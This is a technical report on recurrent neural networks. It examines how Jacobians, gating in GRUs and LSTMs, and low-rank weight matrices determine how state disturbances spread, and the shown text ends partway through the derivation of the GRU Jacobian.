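# Input-dependent connectivity in gated recurrent networks and the limits of predictions from low-rank weights

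## Recurrent networks, gates, Jacobians and rank

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. The state has one number for each unit of the network and holds everything the network retains about earlier items. Engineers have trained recurrent networks to translate text and recognise speech, and neuroscientists train them as models of circuits in the brain.

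One way to study a recurrent network is to disturb its state slightly and track whether the disturbance grows or dies out, and how many units it reaches. In the simplest networks, we can predict much of this from the weight matrix, the table of connection strengths between units. This is especially true if the matrix has low rank, which means roughly that it acts along only a few directions. Prediction is harder for two of the best-known recurrent designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), because they contain gates. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals and change with the input and the state, so the effective connections between units change even though the stored weights are fixed.

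### The plain and leaky networks

Write $h_t$ for the state at step $t$, a vector with one entry for each of $d$ units, and $x_t$ for the input. The plain network, also called the vanilla or Elman network, has the update

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b).$$

The recurrent weight matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and its entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The matrix $V$ holds the input weights and $b$ is a constant offset. The function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately; it is usually tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. (Many papers write $U$ for the recurrent matrix and $W$ for the input matrix.)

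A plain network overwrites its whole state at every step. The leaky network keeps a fixed share of it:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\phi(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b).$$

Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives the leaky update from a continuous-time network by speeding up its clock by a factor $\alpha$ and then advancing it in steps of length one. So $\alpha$ is an update rate, and $1/\alpha$ is the time scale, in steps, on which the state changes. Livi then lets the clock speed vary by replacing the constant $\alpha$ with a gate, which the network computes at each step from its state and input.

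### The GRU and the LSTM

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the GRU. With offsets added, as most later papers have them, its equations are

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + V_z x_t + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + V_r x_t + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + V_h x_t + b_h)$$
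$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any real number to one between 0 and 1. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate, the state the network would move to if it kept none of its old state. The reset gate $r_t$ scales down the old state used to compute the candidate. When $r_t$ is near 0 for all units, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the old state with the candidate. It plays the same role as $1-\alpha$ in the leaky network, but each unit has its own value, which changes from step to step.

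Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, accordingly treat the update gate as an adaptive time constant. If $z$ stays at 0.99, a unit keeps 37% of its old value after 100 steps through this route alone; if $z$ stays at 0.5, it keeps only 0.1% after ten. The update gate cannot change where the network comes to rest under a constant input, because a state that has stopped changing satisfies $h = z \odot h + (1-z)\odot\tilde h$, which gives $h = \tilde h$ for any $z<1$. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) point out in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* that the gate nevertheless strongly affects how the network reacts to a disturbance around these resting states.

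The LSTM is older and has more parts. In the version that Can and colleagues analyse, the updates are

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

An LSTM carries forward two vectors, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$, and its "state" means both together, $2d$ numbers in all. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept (despite the name, a value near 1 keeps it). The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state the other units receive. In a GRU, the shares of old and new content add up to one, whereas an LSTM cell can keep all of its old content and add new content at full strength. Some versions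 of the LSTM, including the one in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), also feed the cell state directly into the gates.

A plain network has one recurrent matrix, a GRU has three and an LSTM has four, so the phrase "the weight matrix" is ambiguous for a gated network.

Papers differ in how they define the update gate $z$. In this report, $z$ near 1 always keeps the old state and $z$ near 0 replaces it, as in the equations of Cho, Can and Jordan and their colleagues. Chung and colleagues, including Cho, swapped the two roles half a year after the original paper, and both conventions are still in use. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses the swapped form, as does Livi. An update gate described as "near 1" can therefore mean that the network keeps its old state or that it replaces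 it. Formulas from papers that use the swapped form have been converted to match this report.

The other difference is where the reset gate acts. In the GRU equations above, it multiplies the old state before the matrix $W_h$ does. Among software libraries, PyTorch applies it afterwards, as $r_t \odot (W_h h_{t-1})$, and Keras offers both orders. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the two orders performed equally well. But the order matters for connectivity, because a gate applied before $W_h$ scales its columns, which are each unit's outgoing connections, while a gate applied after it scales its rows, which are the incoming connections.

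### How a disturbance travels

Take a network at some state and input, and change the previous state by a small amount $\delta_{t-1}$. To a good approximation the next state changes by

$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the one-step Jacobian $J_t$ is the rate at which unit $i$'s next value changes with unit $j$'s current value. For the plain network, the chain rule gives $J_t = D_t W$, where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of each unit's slope of $\phi$. With tanh, the slope is $1 - h_t^2$, which is 1 when a unit's value is 0 and close to 0 when its value is near $-1$ or $1$.

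Over several steps the Jacobians multiply:

$$\delta_{t+k} = J_{t+k}\cdots J_{t+2}\,J_{t+1}\,\delta_t.$$

This is the Jacobian product. Training also depends on it, because backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight should change, sends error signals backwards through it. If the product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps, so do the error signals.

Two units are enough to see it work. Let

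$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that unit 2 feeds unit 1 but nothing runs the other way. Suppose the inputs drive the state to $(0,\ 0.6)$ and then to $(0.8,\ 0)$. The slopes are $(1,\ 0.64)$ at the first step and $(0.36,\ 1)$ at the second, which gives

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.36 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_2J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.295 \\ 0 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

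Raising unit 2 by 0.01 at the start produces a disturbance of $(0.01,\ 0.0032)$ after one step and about $(0.0030,\ 0.0016)$ after two. Raising unit 1 instead never affects unit 2, because the lower-left entry of $W$ is zero and stays zero through every multiplication.

If the inputs drive the network through the same two states in the opposite order, the push to unit 2 ends up as $(0.0068,\ 0.0016)$, which is more than twice as large in unit 1 as with the first order. If the network had stayed at zero throughout, where both Jacobians equal $W$, the push would have ended up as $(0.0100,\ 0.0025)$. So even without gates, the weights in this example determine only which paths the push can take, and the trajectory determines how much of it gets through.

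The leaky network adds one more piece. Its Jacobian is

$$J_t = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha D_t W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal part, $(1-\alpha)I$, is the carry term, by which each unit keeps a share of its own old value. The rest, $\alpha D_t W$, is the coupling part. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) makes nearly the same split for gated networks, into a "transport" operator and a "recurrent mixing" correction. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the two units at zero, a push of 0.01 to unit 2 becomes $(0.001,\ 0.0095)$ after one step: most of it simply stays where it was. The Jacobians of the GRU and the LSTM also have a carry term, but their coupling parts are longer, since a disturbance of the state moves the gates as well.

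### Low-rank weights

A weight matrix has low rank if one can write it as

$$W = MN^{\mathsf T},$$

where $M$ and $N$ have $d$ rows each but only $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. For 1,000 units and $r = 3$, the 6,000 numbers in $M$ and $N$ fix all million entries of $W$. The case $r = 1$ fits on a line. Take $m = (1, 2, 0)$ and $n = (0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Then

$$W = m\,n^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

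Applying $W$ to a disturbance $\delta$ multiplies $m = (1, 2, 0)$ by a single number, $n\cdot\delta = 0.5\,(\delta_1 - \delta_3)$, so the result always lies along $m$. A push of 0.01 to unit 1 gives $(0.005,\ 0.01,\ 0)$. A push to unit 2 gives zero, and so do equal pushes to units 1 and 3, which cancel in $n\cdot\delta$.

A matrix responds only to the part of its input that lies in its row space, here the line through $n$, and its output lies in its column space, here the line through $m$. In general the columns of $N$ span the row space and the columns of $M$ span the column space. Low rank is therefore attractive for predicting a network's behaviour, since $M$ and $N$ determine in advance the few patterns that $W$ can pick up and the few that it can produce. A static low-rank prediction is a claim about how disturbances spread that is based on $M$ and $N$ alone, without the input or the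 trajectory.

The carry term already complicates predictions from low-rank weights. The push to unit 2 that $W$ maps to zero would vanish in one step in a plain network, but a leaky network with $\alpha = 0.1$ would keep 90% of it after one step.

### Four ways to measure rank

In practice, matrices seldom have exactly low rank, so we need a way to measure how close they are to it. All the usual measures start from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches them.

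The algebraic rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which equals the dimension of its row space and of its column space. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed because a tiny change in the matrix can change the rank. A trained weight matrix will nearly always have full algebraic rank because of small numerical noise.

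The stable rank is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

the sum of the squared singular values over the largest squared. It lies between 1 and the algebraic rank, and, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, it changes continuously with the matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of singular values that halve each time: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The algebraic rank grows with every value one adds, while the stable rank never passes 4/3.

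The 99% energy rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the sum of all the squares. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, apply it to all the recurrent matrices of a gated network joined into one. By this measure, their trained GRUs and LSTMs had high-rank weights. The top-$r$ energy share is the fraction of the same sum that comes from the $r$ largest squares, with $r$ chosen in advance. Livi calls it cumulative energy and uses it with $r = 10$ on Jacobian products.

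If a matrix has singular values 10, 3, 1 and 0.1, their squares are 100, 9, 1 and 0.01, which sum to 110.01.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | four non-zero values | 4 |
| Stable rank | 110.01 / 100 | 1.10 |
| 99% energy rank | one value gives 90.9%, two give 99.1% | 2 |
| Top-$r$ energy share | $r$ = 1, 2, 3 | 90.9%, 99.1%, 99.99% |

The same matrix has rank 4, 2 or 1.1 depending on the measure, so saying that a network "has low rank" means little without naming the measure. With a threshold of 99.5%, the energy rank would be 3.

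All the measures except the algebraic rank also compare each direction with the strongest one, which can be misleading when studying how disturbances spread. The third singular value in the example is 1 and contributes under 1% of the energy, but a disturbance along that direction comes out the same size as it went in.

A gate vector acts as a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, which is invertible. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one never changes its algebraic rank, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that it can push the stable rank to its maximum or minimum. For example, if a diagonal matrix holds the four singular values above, multiplying it by gates of 0.005, 0.0167, 0.05 and 0.5 makes every diagonal entry about 0.05 and raises the stable rank from 1.1 to 4. These gate values are contrived, but they show that a low stable rank in the weights does not guarantee one in the Jacobian.

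### Effective connectivity

Effective connectivity here means the coupling between units at a given moment, as measured by the one-step Jacobian, rather than the stored weights. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of models fitted to a simulated zebrafish, uses the term in nearly the same sense, defining its effective connectivity matrix as the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the present one. Because the study aims to recover fixed wiring, it computes the Jacobian with zero external input at eleven artificial states, in each of which all units have the same activity. In a gated network, this would discard the changes in connectivity across states and inputs that are of interest here, so the Jacobian has to be computed from the states and inputs that the network actually encounters.

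In brain imaging, the same phrase means the influence that one part of the brain, usually a whole region, has on another. Researchers estimate it by fitting a model to recordings. The related quantity in a trained artificial network is the coupling between single units, which researchers can calculate exactly by differentiating the network's equations.

In a plain network that coupling is $W$ with its rows rescaled. A gated network has several weight matrices, gates that rescale them differently at every step, and a carry term whose rank does not depend on the rank of any of the weight matrices. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) measure how stable rank develops over time in networks without gates and leave the effect of gating to future work. Can we still predict from the weights alone how a disturbance spreads once gates are present?

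## What low-rank weights predict in networks without gates

In networks without gates, low-rank weights partly predict how a disturbance spreads. If the weights of a leaky network have exactly low rank, a theorem limits the directions in which a disturbance can have any effect beyond fading away. This holds for every input and any number of steps. The theorem does not determine how fast the disturbance grows or shrinks in those directions, which depends on the input even without gates. Trained networks are harder to predict, partly because the directions with the largest singular values are not always the ones that matter.

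### Activity in a few dimensions

The theory goes back to Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. They noticed that several older methods for designing networks produce low-rank weights. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, has one rank-one term in its weights for each item it stores, and feeding an output back into a network also adds a rank-one term. They therefore studied weight matrices that are the sum of a low-rank part that is known exactly and a random part for which only the statistics are known.

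Take the rank-one case, with $d$ units and a low-rank part $mn^{\mathsf T}/d$. Let the vector $v$ be the pattern in which a constant input reaches the units. At equilibrium, the total input to unit $i$, averaged over the random part, is

$$\kappa\, m_i + v_i, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j n_j\,\phi_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ is the average activity of unit $j$. The network's response therefore lies in the plane through $m$ and $v$, and the single number $\kappa$ gives its position along $m$.

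Since $\kappa$ measures how much the activity overlaps with $n$, we can work out the response from the angles between three vectors. If $n$ is perpendicular to both $m$ and $v$, then $\kappa$ is zero and the network only passes on the input pattern. If $n$ overlaps with $v$ but not with $m$, a stronger input produces more activity along $m$. If $n$ overlaps strongly enough with $m$, the network has two stable states even without input, and a large input along $n$ removes one of them. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, the two main directions of the response to a step in the input lay in the predicted plane. Rank two was enough for a fairly demanding task, in which the network receives two streams of noisy evidence and a cue determines which one it should add up.

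As the random connections get stronger, they spread activity over the other $d-2$ directions, weaken the organised activity along $m$, and eventually make the network chaotic. So in this form the theory predicts averages over a large network, and predicts them well only if the random connections do not dominate.

In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) dropped the random part and allowed any low rank $r$. The state then stays in a space with $r$ dimensions plus one for each input, in networks of any size. They also sorted the units into populations, each with its own statistical relation between the entries of $M$, $N$ and the input weights. With a single population, the network can have at most two stable resting states, whatever its rank. With enough populations, a rank-$r$ network can approximate practically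 any $r$-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded range. A rank of 2 therefore means that two variables describe the network's recurrent activity, but we can infer almost nothing about how those variables behave without the actual entries of $M$ and $N$.

### A proof for any input and any number of steps

For disturbances there is a stronger result, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\beta = 1-\alpha$ be the share of its old value that each unit of a leaky network keeps. The weights can act either inside the nonlinearity $\phi$, as in the leaky network introduced earlier, or outside it:

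$$\text{inside:}\quad h_t = \beta h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\phi(MN^{\mathsf T}h_{t-1} + Vx_t + b)$$
$$\text{outside:}\quad h_t = \beta h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\bigl(MN^{\mathsf T}\phi(h_{t-1}) + Vx_t + b\bigr)$$

In the outside form, neuroscientists interpret $h$ as the current flowing into each neuron and $\phi(h)$ as its firing rate. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use this form in continuous time, as do Beiran and colleagues.

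Let $D_t$ again be the diagonal matrix of slopes of $\phi$, taken wherever $\phi$ acts at step $t$. The one-step Jacobians are

$$\text{inside:}\quad J_t = \beta I + \alpha D_t M N^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{outside:}\quad J_t = \beta I + \alpha M N^{\mathsf T} D_t.$$

In the inside form, every Jacobian is $\beta I$ plus a matrix that ends in $N^{\mathsf T}$. We can write it as $\beta I + A_t N^{\mathsf T}$, with $A_t = \alpha D_t M$. Multiplying two of them gives

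$$(\beta I + A_2N^{\mathsf T})(\beta I + A_1N^{\mathsf T}) = \beta^2 I + (\beta A_2 + \beta A_1 + A_2N^{\mathsf T}A_1)\,N^{\mathsf T},$$

which again is a multiple of the identity plus a matrix that ends in $N^{\mathsf T}$. Each further multiplication preserves this form, so after $k$ steps

$$J_{t+k}\cdots J_{t+1} = \beta^k I + B_k N^{\mathsf T}$$

for some matrix $B_k$ with $r$ columns. In the outside form, the extra term begins with $M$ instead of ending in $N^{\mathsf T}$, and the same argument gives $\beta^k I + M C_k$ for some matrix $C_k$ with $r$ rows.

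The inputs and the trajectory affect only $B_k$ and $C_k$. The proof assumes nothing about $B_k$ and $C_k$, so the network does not have to be near a resting state. The proof does require every unit to have the same $\beta$. If $\beta$ differed between units, $N^{\mathsf T}$ would be multiplied on the right by a diagonal matrix and its row space would change, which is the difficulty that gates create.

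Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, proved a version for large disturbances in the inside form. If two states differ only in directions perpendicular to every column of $N$, then $N^{\mathsf T}h$ is the same for both, and so is the nonlinear term. In their continuous-time model, the difference between the states therefore decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the decay time that all units share. Their theorem also covers networks in which each unit combines several low-rank currents nonlinearly, as the branches of a real neuron might.

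### What the weights fix in advance

Call a disturbance silent if it fades at the leak rate and has no other effect. The two forms then allow different predictions:

| | Weights inside $\phi$ | Weights outside $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Silent disturbances | always those perpendicular to the columns of $N$ | at least $d-r$ directions for a given number of steps, but they depend on the trajectory |
| Where other disturbances spread | at most $r$ directions, which depend on the trajectory | always the column space of $M$ |

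Neither form keeps both the silent directions and the destination fixed unless all units have the same slope. Consider the earlier rank-one example, with $m = (1, 2, 0)$, $n = (0.5, 0, -0.5)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If units 1 and 3 are each raised by 0.01, their effects through the recurrent weights cancel at every step in the inside form, whatever the input. In the outside form, they cancel only if units 1 and 3 have the same slope. If the slopes are 1 and 0.5, the increases change unit 2 by 0.0005 at the next step. Apart from what they carry over, units 1 and 2 always change in the ratio 1 to 2 in the outside form, whereas in the inside form the ratio depends on their slopes.

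Dinc and colleagues show that the equations for the $r$ latent variables are the same in both forms if one first smooths the input over time. The forms differ in how the other $d-r$ directions relate to those variables. In the outside form, a disturbance perpendicular to the columns of $M$ still fades at the leak rate, but while it lasts it can change the latent variables through $\phi$.

Apart from the share that each unit carries over, a disturbance fills at most $r$ dimensions at any one moment. At least $d-2r$ singular values of the product of the Jacobians over $k$ steps equal $\beta^k$ exactly. With 1,000 units, rank 3 and $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 994 of the 1,000 singular values after fifty steps are $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. The Jacobian itself still nearly always has algebraic rank 1,000 because of the carry term. Measuring its rank would therefore hide the low-rank structure,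 so we should look for it in the coupling part.

Over a longer period, activity in the inside form can fill many more than $r$ dimensions, because the slopes keep changing the directions in which it spreads. Dinc and colleagues prove that even a single latent variable can produce activity that fills as many dimensions as there are units, so high-dimensional activity is not evidence against low-rank weights.

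### The coupling already depends on the input

The theorem confines the interesting part of a disturbance to $r$ dimensions without determining what happens there. In the inside form, multiplying a disturbance by $N^{\mathsf T}$ gives its $r$ coordinates, and these change by

$$N^{\mathsf T}\delta_t = (\beta I + \alpha K_t)\,N^{\mathsf T}\delta_{t-1}, \qquad K_t = N^{\mathsf T}D_tM.$$

The matrix $K_t$ has only $r$ rows and columns, but it depends on the slopes of all $d$ units. An input that moves some units towards the flat ends of tanh lowers their slopes, which changes $K_t$. The outside form gives the same kind of matrix for disturbances within the column space of $M$.

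Four units and rank one are enough to show how much this can matter. Let $m = (1,1,1,1)$ and $n = (1,1,-1,-1)$, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $K$ is a single number, the slopes of units 1 and 2 minus those of units 3 and 4. Suppose a constant input holds the slopes at one of three settings:

| Slopes of the four units | $K$ | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
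| 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.06 | 1.79 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | −1.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The weights are the same in every row, yet one input makes the disturbance grow and another makes it vanish several times faster than the leak would. All eigenvalues of $W$ are zero, which alone might suggest that disturbances fade at the leak rate. The weights do limit the possible range. Since slopes lie between 0 and 1, $K$ must lie between −2 and 2 here, and the factor per step between 0.7 and 1.1. If every product $m_in_i$ were positive, an input could weaken the feedback but never reverse it.

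Beiran and colleagues derive the same dependence for large networks. Their effective coupling between two latent variables is a sum of contributions from each population, each multiplied by the average slope of that population's units. With one population, changing the slope rescales all the couplings by the same factor. With two or more, an input can strengthen some couplings while weakening others, or change their sign. In this sense, low-rank networks without gates have something that works like a gate, though it acts through the slope of tanh and does not change the carry term.

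Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, trained full-rank networks without gates on a task in which a contextual cue indicates which of two input signals to integrate. They then fitted a rank-one network to the activity and found two populations with strong connections from the cues. Each cue moved these populations to different parts of the tanh curve, raising the slopes of one and lowering those of the other. The fitted network predicted that silencing one population would impair the task in only one context, and that silencing the other would impair it in the other context. Silencing the same units in the original network had these effects.

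The static prediction is complete only when the network is linear, because then every slope is 1 and $K$ never changes. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) show that in a rank-one linear network with one input and one output, four overlaps between pairs of weight vectors determine everything the network does in response to its input. They built two networks with different weights but the same four overlaps, and the two behaved identically, even with noise added to the input, until they were trained further. Because this noise reaches the units through the input weights, the comparison does not cover perturbations of the state in other directions.

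Even with fixed slopes, predicting slow changes from the weights can require great precision. A disturbance of a rank-one network lasts much longer than the leak time only if $K$ is very close to 1. Dinc and colleagues drew the entries of $m$ and $n$ at random from a suitable distribution, with units that respond in about a millisecond. A thousand units were enough for a latent variable that also changed within milliseconds, but one that lasted for seconds required about a million. This is roughly the expected number, because a memory a thousand times longer than a single unit's requires $K$ to be accurate to about one part in a thousand, and random errors in an average over $d$ units shrink only as $1/\sqrt d$.

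### A test with added random connections

Dinc and colleagues also tested the prediction about silent disturbances. They trained a rank-2 network of the inside form to store two bits, each set by an input pulse. The network stored the four combinations of bits as four stable resting states. They worked out from the equations for its two latent variables that a sustained input to the first channel removed two of these states.

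They then added 100 units with nonzero entries in $M$ but zeros in $N$ and in the input weights. The activity of these units followed the stored bits, so anyone recording from them would have thought they were part of the memory. According to the theorem, however, pushing them should not affect the memory. To make the test harder, they also added random connections among all the units, with about twice the standard deviation of the low-rank weights. Pushing the original units changed the stored bits, as expected. The bits did not change when the added units were pushed, and the network quickly returned to its earlier state after those pushes ended.

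The theorem would have guaranteed this outcome without the random connections, but it does not apply here because they mean the weights no longer have low rank. The result is therefore some evidence that the prediction still holds with a substantial amount of unstructured connectivity. However, it comes from one small demonstration, and strong enough random connections would overwhelm the low-rank part.

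### How many directions do trained networks need?

Most trained networks are not built to have low rank. An obvious way to apply the theory to them is to split the weight matrix into modes, one per singular value, and keep only the strongest. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, did this for networks that had to track their position. Their main example is a plain network with 512 units, no gates and no leak. It uses the rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained it by reinforcement learning to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. A cue marked the zone on half of the trials. On the others, the network had to work out its position by adding up its speed over time.

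Low-rank approximations of the weights reproduced only part of the network's performance. The two largest singular values were on average about five times the mean of the rest, and activity in those two modes followed the position on the track. A network rebuilt from the five strongest modes earned over 75% of the reward, but it took at least 224 modes to earn over 99%. At half the training speeds, a network with 128 modes earned nothing on trials without the cue, although the full network performed well. At double the training speeds, low-rank networks stopped less accurately than the full network and needed more than 128 modes to match it.

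The activity was much lower-dimensional than the weights. When Hawes and Nolan kept all the weights but restricted the state to its main directions of variation, 15 directions were enough to earn over 99% of the reward at the trained speeds, while unfamiliar speeds required somewhat more than 35. A direction's share of the variance was still a poor guide to its importance. The sixth direction accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but removing it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%.

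In their most relevant experiment, they changed the simulated animal's speed for a single step while it was moving at constant speed. This caused an error in the position estimate in the first two modes, and the full network corrected this error at the next step. When they cut the weights down to two modes just before the correction, the error remained. Matching the full network's correction took more than 224 modes. So the weak modes, which would barely affect a measure such as the top-$r$ energy share, determined whether the disturbance persisted. In a two-dimensional version of the task, 64 modes were enough for full reward, but the network still navigated inefficiently, and cutting it to two modes again produced large errors after a change of speed.

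These figures describe one representative network. Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks with different designs and random seeds, and about half learned the task well enough to analyse. They report that the main patterns held beyond this one network.

Rank 224 is enough for the task when the directions are picked by singular value, but a better choice of directions might need far fewer. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a large gap of this kind in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*. For each of two tasks, they trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units, with the weights outside the nonlinearity. The first task was to integrate one of two signals depending on context, and the second was to produce sine waves of a given frequency. In one example network per task, they added singular directions, strongest first, until the error was at most four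 times that of the full network. This took 88 directions for the first task and 86 for the second.

Performance did not improve steadily as directions were added. In one network, it was much worse with 61 directions than with 60, because the extra direction slightly changed the dynamics near the start of a trial and sent the state towards the wrong answer.

Krause and colleagues then chose directions by their effect. At more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, they searched for the direction whose removal from the column space of $W$ would change the next state the most. They pooled the results over all these states and called the leading directions operative dimensions. They did the same for the row space. Far fewer of these were enough for the original performance:

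| Task | Singular directions | Operative column dimensions | Operative row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The operative dimensions aligned only weakly with the strongest singular directions, which is less surprising given what the search finds. In a network of the outside form, the column direction with the greatest effect at a given state is the direction of the recurrent input $W\phi(h)$ at that state. The operative column dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input along the trajectories the network visits. Training changes $W$ along only a few directions, so much of $W$ is left over from its random starting values, and this remainder can have large singular values without contributing to the task.

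Operative dimensions restore a low-rank description, but they depend on the trajectories as well as the weights, so a prediction based on them is no longer static. They also depend on the task condition. In the integration task, directions found in one context gave poor performance in the other, whereas directions found on trials with one choice worked fairly well for the other choice.

Valente and colleagues reproduced their full-rank networks on the context task with a rank-one network fitted to the original networks' activity. When they instead truncated the original weights by singular value, they needed rank four or five, and much more with some training settings. Some tasks require more dimensions however one chooses them. When a network had to recall the input from $K$ steps back, the rank of the fitted network rose in proportion to $K$.

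So the large ranks that Hawes and Nolan report may partly reflect their choice of directions, but I don't expect that to explain all of them. Both of the methods that need fewer directions find them from the states that a network ordinarily visits, and Krause and colleagues acknowledge that their method need only reproduce the dynamics at the sampled states. Their reduced networks did tolerate the noise added during testing, so they seem able to handle small disturbances near the usual trajectories. Unfamiliar speeds take a network further from those trajectories, and it is unclear whether a refitted low-rank network could handle them.

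Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one networks to activity from a rank-one network whose weights they knew. The fitted weights correlated only 0.57 with the true ones. The correlation rose to 0.99 after they removed the parts of $n$ that, according to the theory, don't affect ordinary trajectories. Those parts can still matter when a disturbance pushes the state in a new direction, so two networks with similar ordinary activity may propagate the same disturbance differently.

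## What gates do to the Jacobian

The proof for leaky networks fails for GRUs and LSTMs because each unit keeps its own share of its old value, and that share changes at every step. Low-rank weights still let only a few directions of a disturbance pass between units at each step. But those directions depend on the gates, so new ones accumulate over time, and after enough steps the low rank may no longer restrict how a disturbance spreads. In a network with a single gate for all its units, however, the static prediction holds almost unchanged.

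### The GRU's Jacobian, term by term

The GRU's update is $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot\tilde h_t$. A small change $\delta$ in $h_{t-1}$ affects $h_t$ directly through the first term and indirectly through the update gate $z_t$ and the candidate $\tilde h_t$.

The direct route contributes $z_t \odot \delta$: each unit keeps a share of its own disturbance.

The update gate changes by $z_t \odot (1-z_t) \odot W_z\delta$, because the slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. Raising a unit's gate moves its new value away from the candidate and towards the old state, so this change enters $h_t$ multiplied by $h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t$.

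A small disturbance $\delta$ to $h_{t-1}$ changes the candidate's input $r_t \odot h_{t-1}$ in two ways. The reset gate scales the disturbance, which gives $r_t\odot\delta$, and the disturbance also changes the gate itself, which adds $h_{t-1}\odot r_t\odot(1-r_t)\odot W_r\delta$. Multiplying the sum by $W_h$, then elementwise by the slope of tanh and by $1-z_t$, gives the change in $h_t$ that comes through the candidate.

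Let $Z_t$ and $R_t$ be the diagonal matrices that hold the gates $z_t$ and $r_t$, let $D_t$ hold the slopes of the candidate's tanh, and let

$$G_t = \mathrm{diag}\bigl((h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t)\odot z_t\odot(1-z_t)\bigr), \qquad H_t = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(h_{t-1}\odot r_t\odot(1-r_t)\bigr).$$

Adding up the contributions gives

$$J_t = Z_t + (I-Z_t)D_tW_hR_t + (I-Z_t)D_tW_hH_tW_r + G_tW_z,$$

which is the Jacobian that Can and colleagues derive, in different notation.

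| Term | Source | Vanishes for a unit when |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_t$ | the share of its old value that each unit keeps | its update gate is 0 |
| $(I-Z_t)D_tW_hR_t$ | the candidate, with the reset gate held still | its update gate is 1 or its tanh is flat |
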